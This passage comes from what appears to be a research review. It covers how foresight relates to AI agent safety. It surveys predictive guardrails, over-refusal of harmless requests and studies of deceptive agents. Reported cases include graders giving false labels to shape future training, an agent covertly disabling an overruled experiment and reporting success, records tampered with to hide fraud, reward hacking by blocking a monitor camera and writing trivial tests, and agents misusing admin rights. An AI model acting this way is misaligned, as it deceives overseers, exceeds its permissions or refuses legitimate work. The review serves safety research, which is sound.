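A SafePred check takes several seconds because a language model has to write out its forecast. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written forecast with a small neural network that keeps a running numerical summary of what the agent has done. For each proposed action, the network predicts the next summary and derives two scores, one for immediate danger and one for risk that has built up over earlier steps. The second score is meant to catch harm from a series of steps that each look routine, such as when an agent leaks an internal file by finding it, moving it to a workspace folder and later creating a public link to that folder.

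DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check. With an agent built on GPT-5.1, it reached a safety rate of 72.92 per cent while preserving 90.38 per cent of the agent's usefulness. Lin and colleagues also compared it with SafePred on SafetyDrift, a benchmark of slowly accumulating risks. DreamGuard caught 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7 per cent of safe ones, while SafePred caught only 37.0 per cent and raised false alarms on 44.4 per cent. DreamGuard had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on other examples from SafetyDrift. On AgentDojo, a benchmark it had not trained on, it caught 76.9 per cent of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 29.4 per cent of safe ones.

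Another experiment separates the effect of prediction from that of knowing which outcomes are bad. Lin and colleagues trained a version of their system that learned how situations develop but skipped the later training in which examples of harm reshape the model's internal summary. On a third benchmark, this version stepped in before the first dangerous action in 9.8 per cent of unsafe runs, compared with 34.8 per cent for the full system.

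### Advisory and binding forecasts

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most thorough test so far. It compared agents under three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no outside forecasts. In the advisory arrangement, it could query a world model about an action and decide for itself how to use the answer. In the binding arrangement, a gate checked proposed actions and sent risky ones back for revision, much as SafePred does. The same language model normally served as both agent and world model.

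On digital workflows, the researchers scored safety by how well the agent stayed within its permitted tools, resources and information flows. Both scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Safety: no forecast | Safety: advisory | Safety: binding | Completion: no forecast | Completion: advisory | Completion: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
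| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

Binding forecasts raised safety for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. GPT-5.6-Terra gained 5.78 points of safety but lost 4.66 points of completion, while Gemini-3.7-Flash lost no completion. Average token use, a measure of computation, rose to 6.3 times the level without forecasts.

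Advisory forecasts helped much less, and two agents became less safe. The drop in safety for Qwen3.5-27B is probably not due to chance, because it recurred when Zhao and colleagues replaced its world model with Gemini-3.7-Flash and then with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agents consulted the world model in only 25 to 47 per cent of runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the change turned an unsafe action into a safe one at most a fifth of the time.

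Some of the recorded reasoning suggests how a forecast can lead to harm. One agent had drafted a compliance report and consulted the world model because filing the report would be irreversible. The model forecast zero risk. The agent treated this fallible forecast as permission to file the report, and the evaluator found that the agent had broken an access rule. There are too few such cases to show how often this happens.

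The results for simulated household tasks are less clear. Under binding forecasts, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20.4 to 33.0 per cent for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell by between 0.6 and 7.1 points for the other three agents. Some of these changes are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra's share was 5.5 points lower in the advisory household runs than in the runs without forecasts, but it never consulted the world model, so the forecasts cannot have caused the difference. The household results therefore give little reason to think that binding forecasts made most agents less safe, though they do not show a general benefit either.

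Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts on their own, by having seven models predict which later actions in recorded runs would be risky. Several models missed many more risks when predicting beyond the current action, even where their overall accuracy did not fall much. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most actions are harmless. If 10 actions in 100 are risky, a model that labels all 100 safe is 90 per cent accurate but misses all 10 risky ones. Predicting further ahead is also harder because the model has to predict what the agent will do next.

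### What happened when the forecasts were wrong

The researchers then altered the forecasts in the binding arrangement. When they replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.10 to 88.56 and its completion score fell from 82.41 to 71.92. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains do not depend on faithful use of the forecast's content.

That conclusion needs qualifying, because four of the five kinds of tampering left the world model's verdict on whether the action was risky unchanged. The gate could still use a real forecast, and the agent lost only the explanation. These results suggest that the verdict produced most of the safety and the explanation helped the agent find another way to finish the task, which fits what happened when Chen and colleagues removed SafePred's advice.

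Only the fifth kind of tampering reversed the gate's verdict, so that it tended to stop harmless actions and allow risky ones. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose to 90.13, but its completion score fell to 13.67. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 100 for safety and 4.70 for completion. An agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a completion score. The study did not include a gate that blocked actions at random as often as the real one, which would have shown how much of the gain from the untampered gate came from prediction and how much from blocking actions.

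In a final variation, the researchers replaced the forecast with a trial run of each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result against the safety rules. Violations still occurred later in the runs. Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.71 for safety, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. Gemini-3.7-Flash's safety score rose from 72.20 to 82.38, with slightly higher completion. Accurate information about the next step can therefore help some agents considerably, but it cannot rule out a harm that takes several individually acceptable steps.

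### The prediction-to-action gap

Another household run shows how a correct forecast can fail to prevent harm. The agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model predicted the same hazard but gave it less weight. Its output described pouring as the core of the task and the danger as manageable with careful technique. It put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

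The gap also appears in agents that have no separate world model. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave models three tests built from the same 328 risky episodes. In one episode, a user's disk was nearly full and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered. The models said yes more than 98 per cent of the time when asked in general terms whether such an action was risky. They recognised the risk in 78.2 per cent of cases on average when shown the full record of an episode, but acted safely in only 13.3 per cent when put in the agent's place just before the risky action.

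The method partly explains the size of that drop. Every episode was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly on the first two tests, and the researchers had chosen episodes in which agents had already gone wrong. The models are also old by current standards. The remedies are more informative, because they left the models' knowledge unchanged. GPT-4o acted safely in 9.1 per cent of cases with ordinary instructions and in 53.6 per cent with a safety reminder. It did so in 72.3 per cent when a second copy of GPT-4o, given a general description of the situation, reviewed each proposed action and could reject it. A reviewer that rejected everything would also score well on this measure, but the effect of the reminder alone suggests that much of the harm came from the model not using knowledge it had.

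This makes it less likely that better forecasts alone will make agents safe. It also suggests working on reviewers that make a model act on dangers it already recognises. These are less likely than better forecasts to help a harmful agent, because they teach the model nothing new about the world.

The worry is also somewhat weaker, because a forecast that an agent ignores cannot help it deceive anyone. The agents that Qian and colleagues tested made poor use of a perfect simulator even for ordinary tasks. This protection may not last, because developers have a commercial reason to train agents to use forecasts. Most of that training rewards completing the task, so an agent could learn to act on forecasts that bear on its goal while still ignoring forecasts of harm to other people.

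### Alarming words and harmful results

A chatbot that decides whether to answer a question also has to judge consequences. Wu, Quan and colleagues argue in *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) that models often judge by the wording instead, a failure they call consequence-blindness. The word "kill" may lead a model to refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. A model may also answer a dangerous question that is phrased mildly.

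Their benchmark has 600 requests that combine alarming or neutral wording with harmful or harmless results. Among the 12 models they tested, those that answered fewer harmful requests mostly refused more harmless ones. Gemma-3-12B answered 68.6 per cent of the harmful requests in neutral wording and refused 18.5 per cent of the harmless ones in alarming wording. Llama-3-8B answered 17.9 per cent of the same harmful requests and refused 64.6 per cent of the harmless ones. Extra reasoning did not reliably help. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering refused 57.5 per cent of the harmless requests, while the ordinary version refused 38.2 per cent.

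Wu and colleagues then trained two small models on 4,000 examples of written reasoning about what would follow from an answer. The share of disguised harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered fell from 60.6 to 16.7 per cent, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 26.0 to 53.2 per cent. Most of the change on this benchmark was therefore a general shift towards refusal. After training on the same requests with ordinary safety reasoning, the model answered 19.5 per cent of the harmful requests and refused 55.0 per cent of the harmless ones, so the focus on consequences improved both figures by only two or three points. On a separate test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, however, the share that the trained Qwen model answered rose from 65.6 to 70.6 per cent.

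Scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense barely changed, which is modest evidence that developers can change how a model responds to consequences without making it more capable overall. But those tests do not measure planning.

The researchers also looked for signs of foresight inside the models. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, using only requests whose wording and results matched, and then tested it on requests where the two conflicted. Using activity from the middle layers, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless results almost perfectly. The model therefore had the information but did not consistently use it in its answer. Tang and colleagues found the same gap in agents, but their evidence came from answers to questions rather than internal activity.

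### Training on simulated consequences

If a model does not use its foresight when it answers, developers can use that foresight to train it. In *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model simulated what might happen if people acted on a piece of advice. It listed possible events and further events they could cause, and estimated how likely and how severe each would be. It then described how the most likely and most serious events would affect particular groups, such as small business owners. The model that gave the advice used this feedback to rewrite it, and the researchers trained that model to prefer the rewritten version so that it no longer needed the simulation.

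In an example resembling the Volkswagen emissions scandal, a user asked for software that would detect an emissions test and adjust the engine to pass it. The model first explained how to build it. After the simulation predicted a regulatory investigation and a public outcry, the model revised its answer and advised strongly against the plan.

After training, the model's answers beat those of a model trained on ordinary AI feedback in 72 per cent of comparisons on one safety benchmark and lost in 6 per cent. On a harder benchmark with many disguised requests, they won 42 per cent of comparisons, lost 17 per cent and tied the rest. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the model chosen for training was an "uncensored" model with plenty of room to improve. Its forecasts were often unreliable, and most of the errors the researchers recorded were predicted events that did not follow from their supposed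 causes.

The simulator does not have to share human values, because it only predicts events. Sun and colleagues present this as an advantage and add that the same strategy could help an agent improve at other objectives. In the emissions example, much of the forecast was about getting caught, and a company determined to cheat would also want that information.

### What policies and vetoes add

In these experiments, turning a forecast into safer behaviour depended mostly on parts of the system outside the forecast. The policies supplied the standard for judging results, and a veto applied even when the agent would otherwise have continued with the task. Zhao and colleagues' agents could ignore advice, but they could not carry out an action that the gate had blocked.

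A rule enforced outside the model can also work in situations where the effects of training don't fully carry over. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small models in an environment where each tool has a label saying whether it only reads information, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. Training raised a small Qwen model's success rate from 74 to 83 per cent in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. But the habit of asking the user before an irreversible action carried over only partly, and adding the labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little. A program that refuses any irreversible action without the user's confirmation would work in the new shop once someone had labelled the tools, and it would not need to forecast anything.

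Such rules interrupt harmless work and miss harms that nobody thought to write down, which is where a forecast is most useful. They also protect people only if the person who writes them wants that. Someone who wanted to delete the accounts records could give SafePred a policy against any action that an auditor would notice. Using the same world model, the guardrail would then reject conspicuous deletions and send the agent back to look for less noticeable ones.

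## Experiments on foresight, deception and power-seeking

An agent has to predict where people will look and what they will think to find a deletion that auditors won't notice. An ideal test of whether such predictions lead to deception would improve only an agent's forecasts of how people react, then compare how often it deceives them before and after. Nobody appears to have done this with a current AI agent, though psychologists have come close with three-year-olds. Most experiments on language models change something related to foresight, such as whether the agent can keep notes, so their evidence is less direct.

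### Children who learned to lie

In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), the psychologist Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues used a game in which a child hides a candy under one of two cups. The experimenter asks where the candy is, picks the cup the child points to, and keeps the candy if it is there, so an honest child always loses. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the study kept only children who told the truth in all ten rounds. The researchers randomly assigned these 42 children, aged around three, to two kinds of training.

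One group practised theory of mind. In a typical exercise, an adult showed the child a pencil box, revealed that it held something else, and asked what someone who had not looked inside would expect to find. The other group did exercises about quantities and physical objects. Each group had six sessions, one every other day, and then played the hiding game again. South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015) reports that children with theory-of-mind training now lied in about 6 of the 10 rounds on average, and the others in fewer than 2. The difference lasted more than a month.

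This experiment comes closer to the ideal test than any other. The training improved scores on theory-of-mind tasks in one group only, which confirmed that it had changed the intended ability. Both groups presumably wanted the candy equally, and nobody taught either group to lie. The second group provides a baseline for lying without the special training, and the difference attributable to the training is a little over four lies in ten rounds.

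The result fits the view that deception needs theory of mind. Lying about the candy makes sense only to a child who predicts that the experimenter will believe the answer and look under the wrong cup. If a three-year-old assumes that everyone knows where the candy is, the child has no reason to expect a lie to work. These children already had a goal that lying would serve, and the training taught them to predict that the experimenter would believe a lie. Agent B was in the same position as the children before the training when it left the database lock alone only because it could not tell when a bypass would go undetected.

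Besides improving forecasts, six sessions with adults and misleading boxes might have taught the children that fooling people is an acceptable game. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, and found that understanding false beliefs did not predict later lying. Two other parts of theory of mind did, namely knowing that people can want different things and knowing that they can lack information. So did the ability to hold back an impulse, which a child needs to avoid blurting out the truth. This study only observed children as they developed, so it is weaker evidence about causes, but it leaves open which part of the training led the honest children to lie.

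Older children can use theory of mind to tell kinder lies. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, four sessions of conversation-based training made children more likely to lie for another person's benefit, but the effect had faded six months later. Understanding other minds better helped one group of children win candy and another be considerate, so the children's goals mattered as well as their ability to predict.

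The result with three-year-olds shows that poor theory of mind can stop an agent from deceiving people when it otherwise would. It is weaker evidence of how much further improvement would matter for AI, because language models already solve the simple false-belief problems the children were learning to solve. Developers also train models to be honest, which may remove the motive to deceive that the children had from the start. Better foresight would make it more important whether the model's objective still gives it that motive.

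### When Claude knew how its labels would be used

The most tightly controlled AI experiment gave models a forecast instead of improving their ability to make one. AI companies often use one language model to grade records of another's behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had models grade 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, on ethical grounds, an instruction from its operator, the organisation using it. In some records the operator wanted help with experiments meant to distress AI systems, and in others it wanted help with a system for monitoring citizens. The grader had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always "non-compliant".

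The experiment varied one sentence about how the company would use the labelled records. In the standard version, it would use records labelled "non-compliant" to discourage similar behaviour in future models, so an honest label would help train the refusals away. In the reversed version, it would use those labelled "compliant" instead, so an honest label would help preserve the refusals. A third version left the sentence out.

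Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 67 of 90 cases (74.4 per cent) with the standard sentence and in 3 of 90 (3.3 per cent) with the reversed sentence. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of cases with the standard sentence, 27.8 per cent with no sentence and 16.7 per cent with the reversed sentence. In some of their written reasoning, the models acknowledged the refusal, then argued that an honest label would teach future models to obey harmful orders.

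The records and the correct answer stayed the same, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. Telling Mythos Preview the consequences made it much less honest when honesty threatened behaviour it favoured, and somewhat more honest when honesty protected that behaviour. Knowing more therefore did not consistently increase or reduce deception. The models were also trying to influence how their developer trained later models, which makes this a small example of influence-seeking as well as deception.

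Part of the effect came from a vague question. Some graders reasoned that refusing an unethical order counted as compliance with a higher rule. When Lynch and colleagues defined any refusal as non-compliance, whatever its motive, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6 to 6.7 per cent. In most of the remaining cases it gave no valid label, usually because it declined to take part. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2 per cent of the time. Another version kept the original vague question but let graders choose a label meaning "decline". Opus 4.8 still gave the false label "compliant" in 16.7 per cent of cases, although it could have declined.

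Models from other companies mislabelled far less often under the standard sentence, at rates from 1.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4 per cent for Kimi K2.6. This does not show that they are more honest in general, because the researchers had selected refusals that Claude models tend to approve of and did not search equally hard for causes that other models might lie to protect.

In another of their simulations, an agent chose between open and hidden resistance by predicting how people would react. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent in an AI laboratory and objected to an experiment, but its managers overruled it. In one run, it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert its colleagues, who would probably restart it. It instead secretly disabled the part it objected to and reported that the job had run successfully. It acted without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs, and did so covertly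 in 11. Eleven other models intervened covertly only once in 220 runs combined, though many intervened openly. The scenario came from a deliberate search for failures, and Gemini wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test, so these rates do not estimate how often models would intervene in ordinary use.

In a third simulation, an agent worked for a company founder who was hiding a payment from investors. GPT-5.5 changed the records to conceal the payment, or otherwise tampered with them, in 13 of 20 runs. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it never mentioned the harm. In other runs it recognised the fraud, then sometimes refused to help and sometimes warned the investors without the founder's knowledge, although OpenAI's rules tell its models not to act as law enforcers.

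Lynch and colleagues conclude that models generally helped with harmful requests when they failed to notice the harm, and undermined the people they worked for when they correctly recognized it. Better foresight could therefore make models less likely to help with harmful requests but more likely to undermine the people they work for. A model that foresees harm also needs to know that it may object or refuse, but may not act on its own to prevent the harm.

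### Bluffing in poker

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) studied predictions that agents formed for themselves. Three copies of Claude Sonnet played 100 hands of Texas Hold'em in each session. The sessions varied in whether the agents could keep notes between hands and whether they had a guide to poker strategy, with five sessions for each of the four combinations. Lin and Hou separately counted simple bluffs, where an agent raised with a weak hand regardless of the opponent, and bluffs that relied on a forecast that a particular opponent would fold.

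| What the agents had | Hands with a simple bluff (%) | Hands with a forecast-based bluff (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and a strategy guide | 25.0 | 18.2 |
| Memory only | 16.4 | 11.6 |
| A strategy guide only | 14.0 | 0 |
| Neither | 19.8 | 0 |

One agent, for example, noted that an opponent folded under pressure late in a hand, then raised three times in a row with weak cards until that opponent gave up. Agents with memory also kept to a standard cautious style of play less often. When both groups had the guide, agents with memory kept to that style in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 79 per cent for agents without memory.

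The experiment varied memory, which is only indirectly related to prediction. Inviting an agent to keep notes may itself prompt it to think about its opponents. Lin and Hou also measured theory of mind from the agents' notes, so agents without notes had little chance of showing any. This may partly explain why Lin and Hou found no forecast-based bluffs in sessions without notes.

Memory did not clearly make the forecasts accurate either. Agents gave their opponents 56 labels, such as "aggressive", and 55.4 per cent matched how the opponent differed from the rest of the table, a rate statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Agents did tend to use stronger descriptions for players who stood out more. Since all the players were copies of one model, they may have had few stable differences to discover. The study therefore shows that agents based bluffs on their beliefs about others,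 but not that more accurate beliefs led to more bluffing.

Bluffing is also a legitimate move that every poker player accepts, so the 18.2 per cent should not be read as a rate of misconduct. Agents with and without memory made simple bluffs at broadly similar rates. An agent can mislead others by habit or by following a general strategy, but it needs a model of a particular person's mind to choose the lie that will work on that person.

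### Lies that can and cannot work

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, used a two-player game to check more directly whether models lie because lying would help them. They tested 18 models without asking any of them to deceive. The model first chose option A or B, then sent the other player a message, and then the other player chose. In a competitive version, the model won points if the two choices matched, and the other player won points if they differed. If the model picked A and told a trusting opponent the truth, the opponent would pick B and the model would get nothing. If it claimed to have picked B, the opponent would pick A and the model would win.

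Taylor and Bergen compared this game with versions that gave the model less reason to lie. In one, both players did best by cooperating. In another, nobody could earn any points. A third kept the competitive rewards but had the other player choose before the message arrived, so the message could not affect the result. They ran each condition 144 times per model and varied the order in which the options appeared.

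Every model misrepresented its choice in at least some conditions, and models generally did so more often when it could benefit them. This suggests that they lied at least partly because of the likely effect, but it doesn't show that any model explicitly worked out that effect. Taylor and Bergen define deception by its function, without reference to intention, so a false message counts if it would help the sender achieve its assigned goal if believed. Deception in this sense can occur without theory of mind, as when a harmless insect has the colours of a wasp.

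Models that did better on reasoning tests also tended to misrepresent their choices more. One of those tests required judging causes, which is close to predicting consequences. But the models also differed in size, training data and age, and any of these could explain the pattern. Many of them, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models, are now several generations old, and newer training may have changed the relationship.

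An agent can lie more often without lying more effectively. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 competitions in which agents bid for a contract, such as a technology consulting project. Each agent had a private profile of its true abilities and costs. A client chose a winner from the agents' public statements, and an auditor who could see the profiles counted the false claims. GPT-4o played both client and auditor. The instructions permitted deception in one condition and did not mention it in another.

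After a session, an agent could also review what had happened, write down a lesson and revise its own instructions once. The table compares agents that submitted a single bid. "Deception density" measures how much of an agent's communication contained deceptive claims.

| Agent | Wins, deception not mentioned (%) | Wins, deception permitted (%) | Wins, not mentioned, after revision (%) | Density, not mentioned (%) | Density, permitted (%) | Density, not mentioned, after revision (%) |
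|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8 | 12 | 44 | 52 | 70 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 40 | 66 | 60 |
| Kimi-K2 | 2 | 0 | 32 | 44 | 64 | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 8 | 48 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
| Grok-4 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 36 | 50 | 48 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4 | 6 | 36 | 54 | 72 | 70 |

Every agent was more deceptive when permitted to deceive, but its win rate hardly changed. In longer exchanges, where bidders could challenge each other's claims, permission raised deception in all seven pairings tested and lowered the reported win rate in six.

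Revising their strategies made the agents both more deceptive and much more successful, and Ying and colleagues conclude that deception wins when agents evolve. But the middle and last columns of each measure show that agents that had revised their strategies were about as deceptive as agents that merely had permission to deceive, or slightly less so. They still won far more often, so the amount of deception cannot explain most of the gain. The agents may have learned which claims the client would believe, which would be a gain in foresight, or they may simply have learned to write better proposals. Nobody measured their forecasts, so the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

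Agents that revised their strategies under an instruction to be honest could also win. Gemini reached a win rate of 100 per cent with a deception density of around 40 per cent. But these agents were hardly honest. Gemini and Kimi made over five false claims per session, more than agents that revised their strategies freely.

Strategies developed with encouragement to deceive carried over better to new competitions. With Qwen, they won in all nine unfamiliar scenarios, while strategies developed under the honesty instruction won in about six. This difference is too small to establish that deception is a more general skill than honest persuasion.

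### Changing what training rewards

Some experiments change an agent's objective rather than its foresight. These are further from the ideal test, but they show whether a capable agent has to deceive people or seek power. In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games with labels for choices that deceive people, harm them or gain power. They compared agents that pursued only points with agents steered towards ethical behaviour, either by an instruction or by a filter that made the agent less likely to pick choices judged immoral. Steering reduced the harmful behaviour but usually lowered the score as well.

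Those agents are far weaker than current ones, and the game writers had decided which choices would be rewarded. MACHIAVELLI is one of the few experiments that measure power-seeking directly, but it did not test whether improving an agent's strategic awareness, meaning its knowledge of what gaining power would bring, makes the agent seek more power. The evidence linking foresight to power-seeking is therefore thinner than the evidence linking foresight to deception.

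Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, changed how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages it because an early step gets credit for every later reward it makes possible:

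r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ · r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² · r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards each action only for its immediate result and for what a supervisor expects it to achieve later:

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the supervisor's approval. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the supervisor predicts those benefits.

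One of the three test environments is a small grid in which an agent should push a single box into a hole. Each box earns 1 point and each step loses 0.01. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box, which lets it score with both. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the cheat takes 25, the intended route scores 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the cheat scores 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. An agent trained to look far enough ahead therefore learns to cheat. Under MONA, blocking the camera loses 0.01 immediately and earns no approval, and the extra point it leads to later is not counted in the reward for that step. The MONA agent pushed one box into the hole, as intended.

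The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, on tasks with two steps.

- In the programming task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which earned a reward for passing those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that it had not seen. With MONA, its measured reward was lower and its programs were better.
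- In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. With MONA, it did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its decisions.

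Both methods used the same rewards and supervision, but differed in whether a reward at the end could reinforce an earlier step. Farquhar and colleagues describe the model's behaviour in the loan task as evading a monitor, because a second model penalised any mention of nationality. But in one run they accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information. The model was probably reluctant to mention nationality before training. Training taught it to pass the information along anyway, but may not have taught it to deceive the monitor in particular.

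MONA leaves the agent's knowledge in place and removes a motive for using it, whereas the children's training gave them a forecast that let them act on a motive they already had. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, its immediate reward and the supervisor's approval, but not later states or rewards. The training therefore doesn't reward an agent for setting up a cheat that takes several steps, even if the agent knows how to do it. The supervisor can supply the foresight that guides long-term behaviour, so the agent does not need a reward for planning many steps ahead by itself.

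The supervisor's foresight did not have to be very good in these experiments. In the programming task, the approval score did not measure how thoroughly the tests covered the problem, which was the weakness the ordinary agent exploited. In the grid, adding random errors to the supervisor's predictions reduced performance, but the researchers could recover most of the loss by training the agent to look a few steps further ahead, without bringing back the cheating.

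The supervisor must predict results rather than wait to see them. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to that copy through the tone of the summary, and the cheating returned. The requirement to predict resembles the rule in LawZero's design that training must not favour a predictor because of what its answers cause. It also rules out a natural way to improve supervision, since people usually learn to judge plans by seeing how they turn out.

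MONA's main drawback is that an agent cannot learn a good long-term strategy if the supervisor fails to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that baffled expert players during a 2016 match and later proved brilliant. A human supervisor using MONA would probably not have approved it. In January 2025, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, whose failures they considered limited enough to handle by monitoring.

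MONA also does not prevent some forms of deception. An agent can still cheat in a single step, for example by telling users what they want to hear. MONA cannot remove a motive that the model acquired in earlier training. Because approval is part of the reward, training still encourages the agent to predict what the supervisor will believe and to make a bad action look promising.

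## What recorded failures show about missing foresight and missing restraint

In an experiment, researchers can choose what an agent knows and what it is rewarded for. After a real failure, investigators have to reconstruct both from the agent's actions and written reasoning. An agent that did harm may have failed to foresee it, foreseen it and given it no weight, or foreseen it and then found a reason to discount it. Better prediction would have helped only in the first case, because in the other two the agent lacked restraint.

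### Ordinary errors and unsafe workarounds

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) ran agents in isolated software environments and made them encounter ordinary errors, such as a missing file, to see how they would respond. The requests were harmless, and nobody tried to trick the agents. The main model was GPT-5, but they also tested other OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.20 and, in a small pilot, Claude Opus 4.8.

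Agents went on to behave unsafely, with at least medium severity, in 1,297 of the 2,000 runs with an error (64.9 per cent). They did so in only one of 406 successful runs of the same tasks without an error. The rate depended heavily on the error, as the figures for the main study show.

| Error | What the user had asked for | Runs with unsafe behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A website refuses further requests for now | Analyse data on the site | 91.7 |
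| A file requires administrator rights | Report one value from the file | 89.4 |
| A file is missing | Summarise the file | 80.6 |
| The agent lacks permission to read a file | Summarise the file | 80.0 |
| A web address leads nowhere | Analyse data at the address | 69.5 |
| A web page loads only in part | Report details from the page | 14.4 |
| A script needs software that does not exist | Run the script | 10.6 |

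Jha and colleagues sorted the behaviour into 13 types. Agents searched far beyond the task, misreported what they had done, contacted strangers, weakened or evaded security barriers, and read or revealed protected information. In one run, a website refused further requests, so the agent looked for the file elsewhere, found the site owner's CV and emailed the owner to ask for the data. The email tool was simulated, so nobody received the message. In another run, the user wanted one value from a file that the agent had no permission to read. The agent discovered that it could use administrator rights and, without asking whether it should, used them to print the system's settings, which revealed the value and an unrelated secret key.

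Little of this looks like a failure of prediction. An agent that emails a stranger presumably knows the email will arrive, but it doesn't treat the lack of permission as a reason to stop.

A case from the preparation of the study is harder to classify. An agent running on GPT-5.2 could not find a text file on a researcher's website, so it downloaded and read every text file in that researcher's public code repositories. One contained test questions for AI safety, including requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. OpenAI blocked the account, and the matter reached university administrators and campus security. The agent could hardly have predicted this, but it would have avoided it by telling the user that the file was missing, which required no prediction.

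Agents left about half of their unsafe behaviour out of their final reports. That figure includes behaviour they had only planned or attempted, but they also omitted 41 per cent of what they had carried out. These omissions left users uninformed, though the agents were not necessarily hiding anything, since several of the requests asked for an answer of only a line or two.

Jha and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before acting. Unsafe behaviour occurred at every level and did not become rarer with more reasoning. Attempts to evade limits on remote access, gain administrator rights or weaken the security of a connection generally became more common. Reasoning gives an agent more chance to foresee harm but also to think of a workaround, and in these runs any added caution did not outweigh the added inventiveness. Five of the 13 types of behaviour also increased steadily from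 older to newer OpenAI models and from smaller to larger ones.

The pilot with Claude comes closer to separating foresight from restraint. In half of its 80 runs, the agent worked in a mode that keeps it going until it reaches the user's goal. The pilot recorded 52 unsafe behaviours in that mode and 39 without it. The model was the same and presumably could foresee the same things, so the difference probably came from the pressure to persist.

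The 64.9 per cent figure covers more than serious harm. It counts as unsafe a broad search of archives and public code sites for a missing file, and the use of administrator rights that the computer grants without a password. Some users would want an assistant to do both. An AI model also labelled the runs, and a second model that checked a sample agreed with it 82 per cent of the time on whether a run contained unsafe behaviour.

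Simple limits on how long an agent can persist prevent some unsafe runs but also cut short successful ones. Runs with unsafe behaviour tended to be longer, so Jha and colleagues calculated the effect of ending every run after a fixed number of steps. A limit of ten steps would have prevented 20 per cent of the unsafe runs and cut short 11 per cent of the successful runs without errors. A limit of three would have prevented 70 per cent of the unsafe runs and cut short half of the successful runs without errors.

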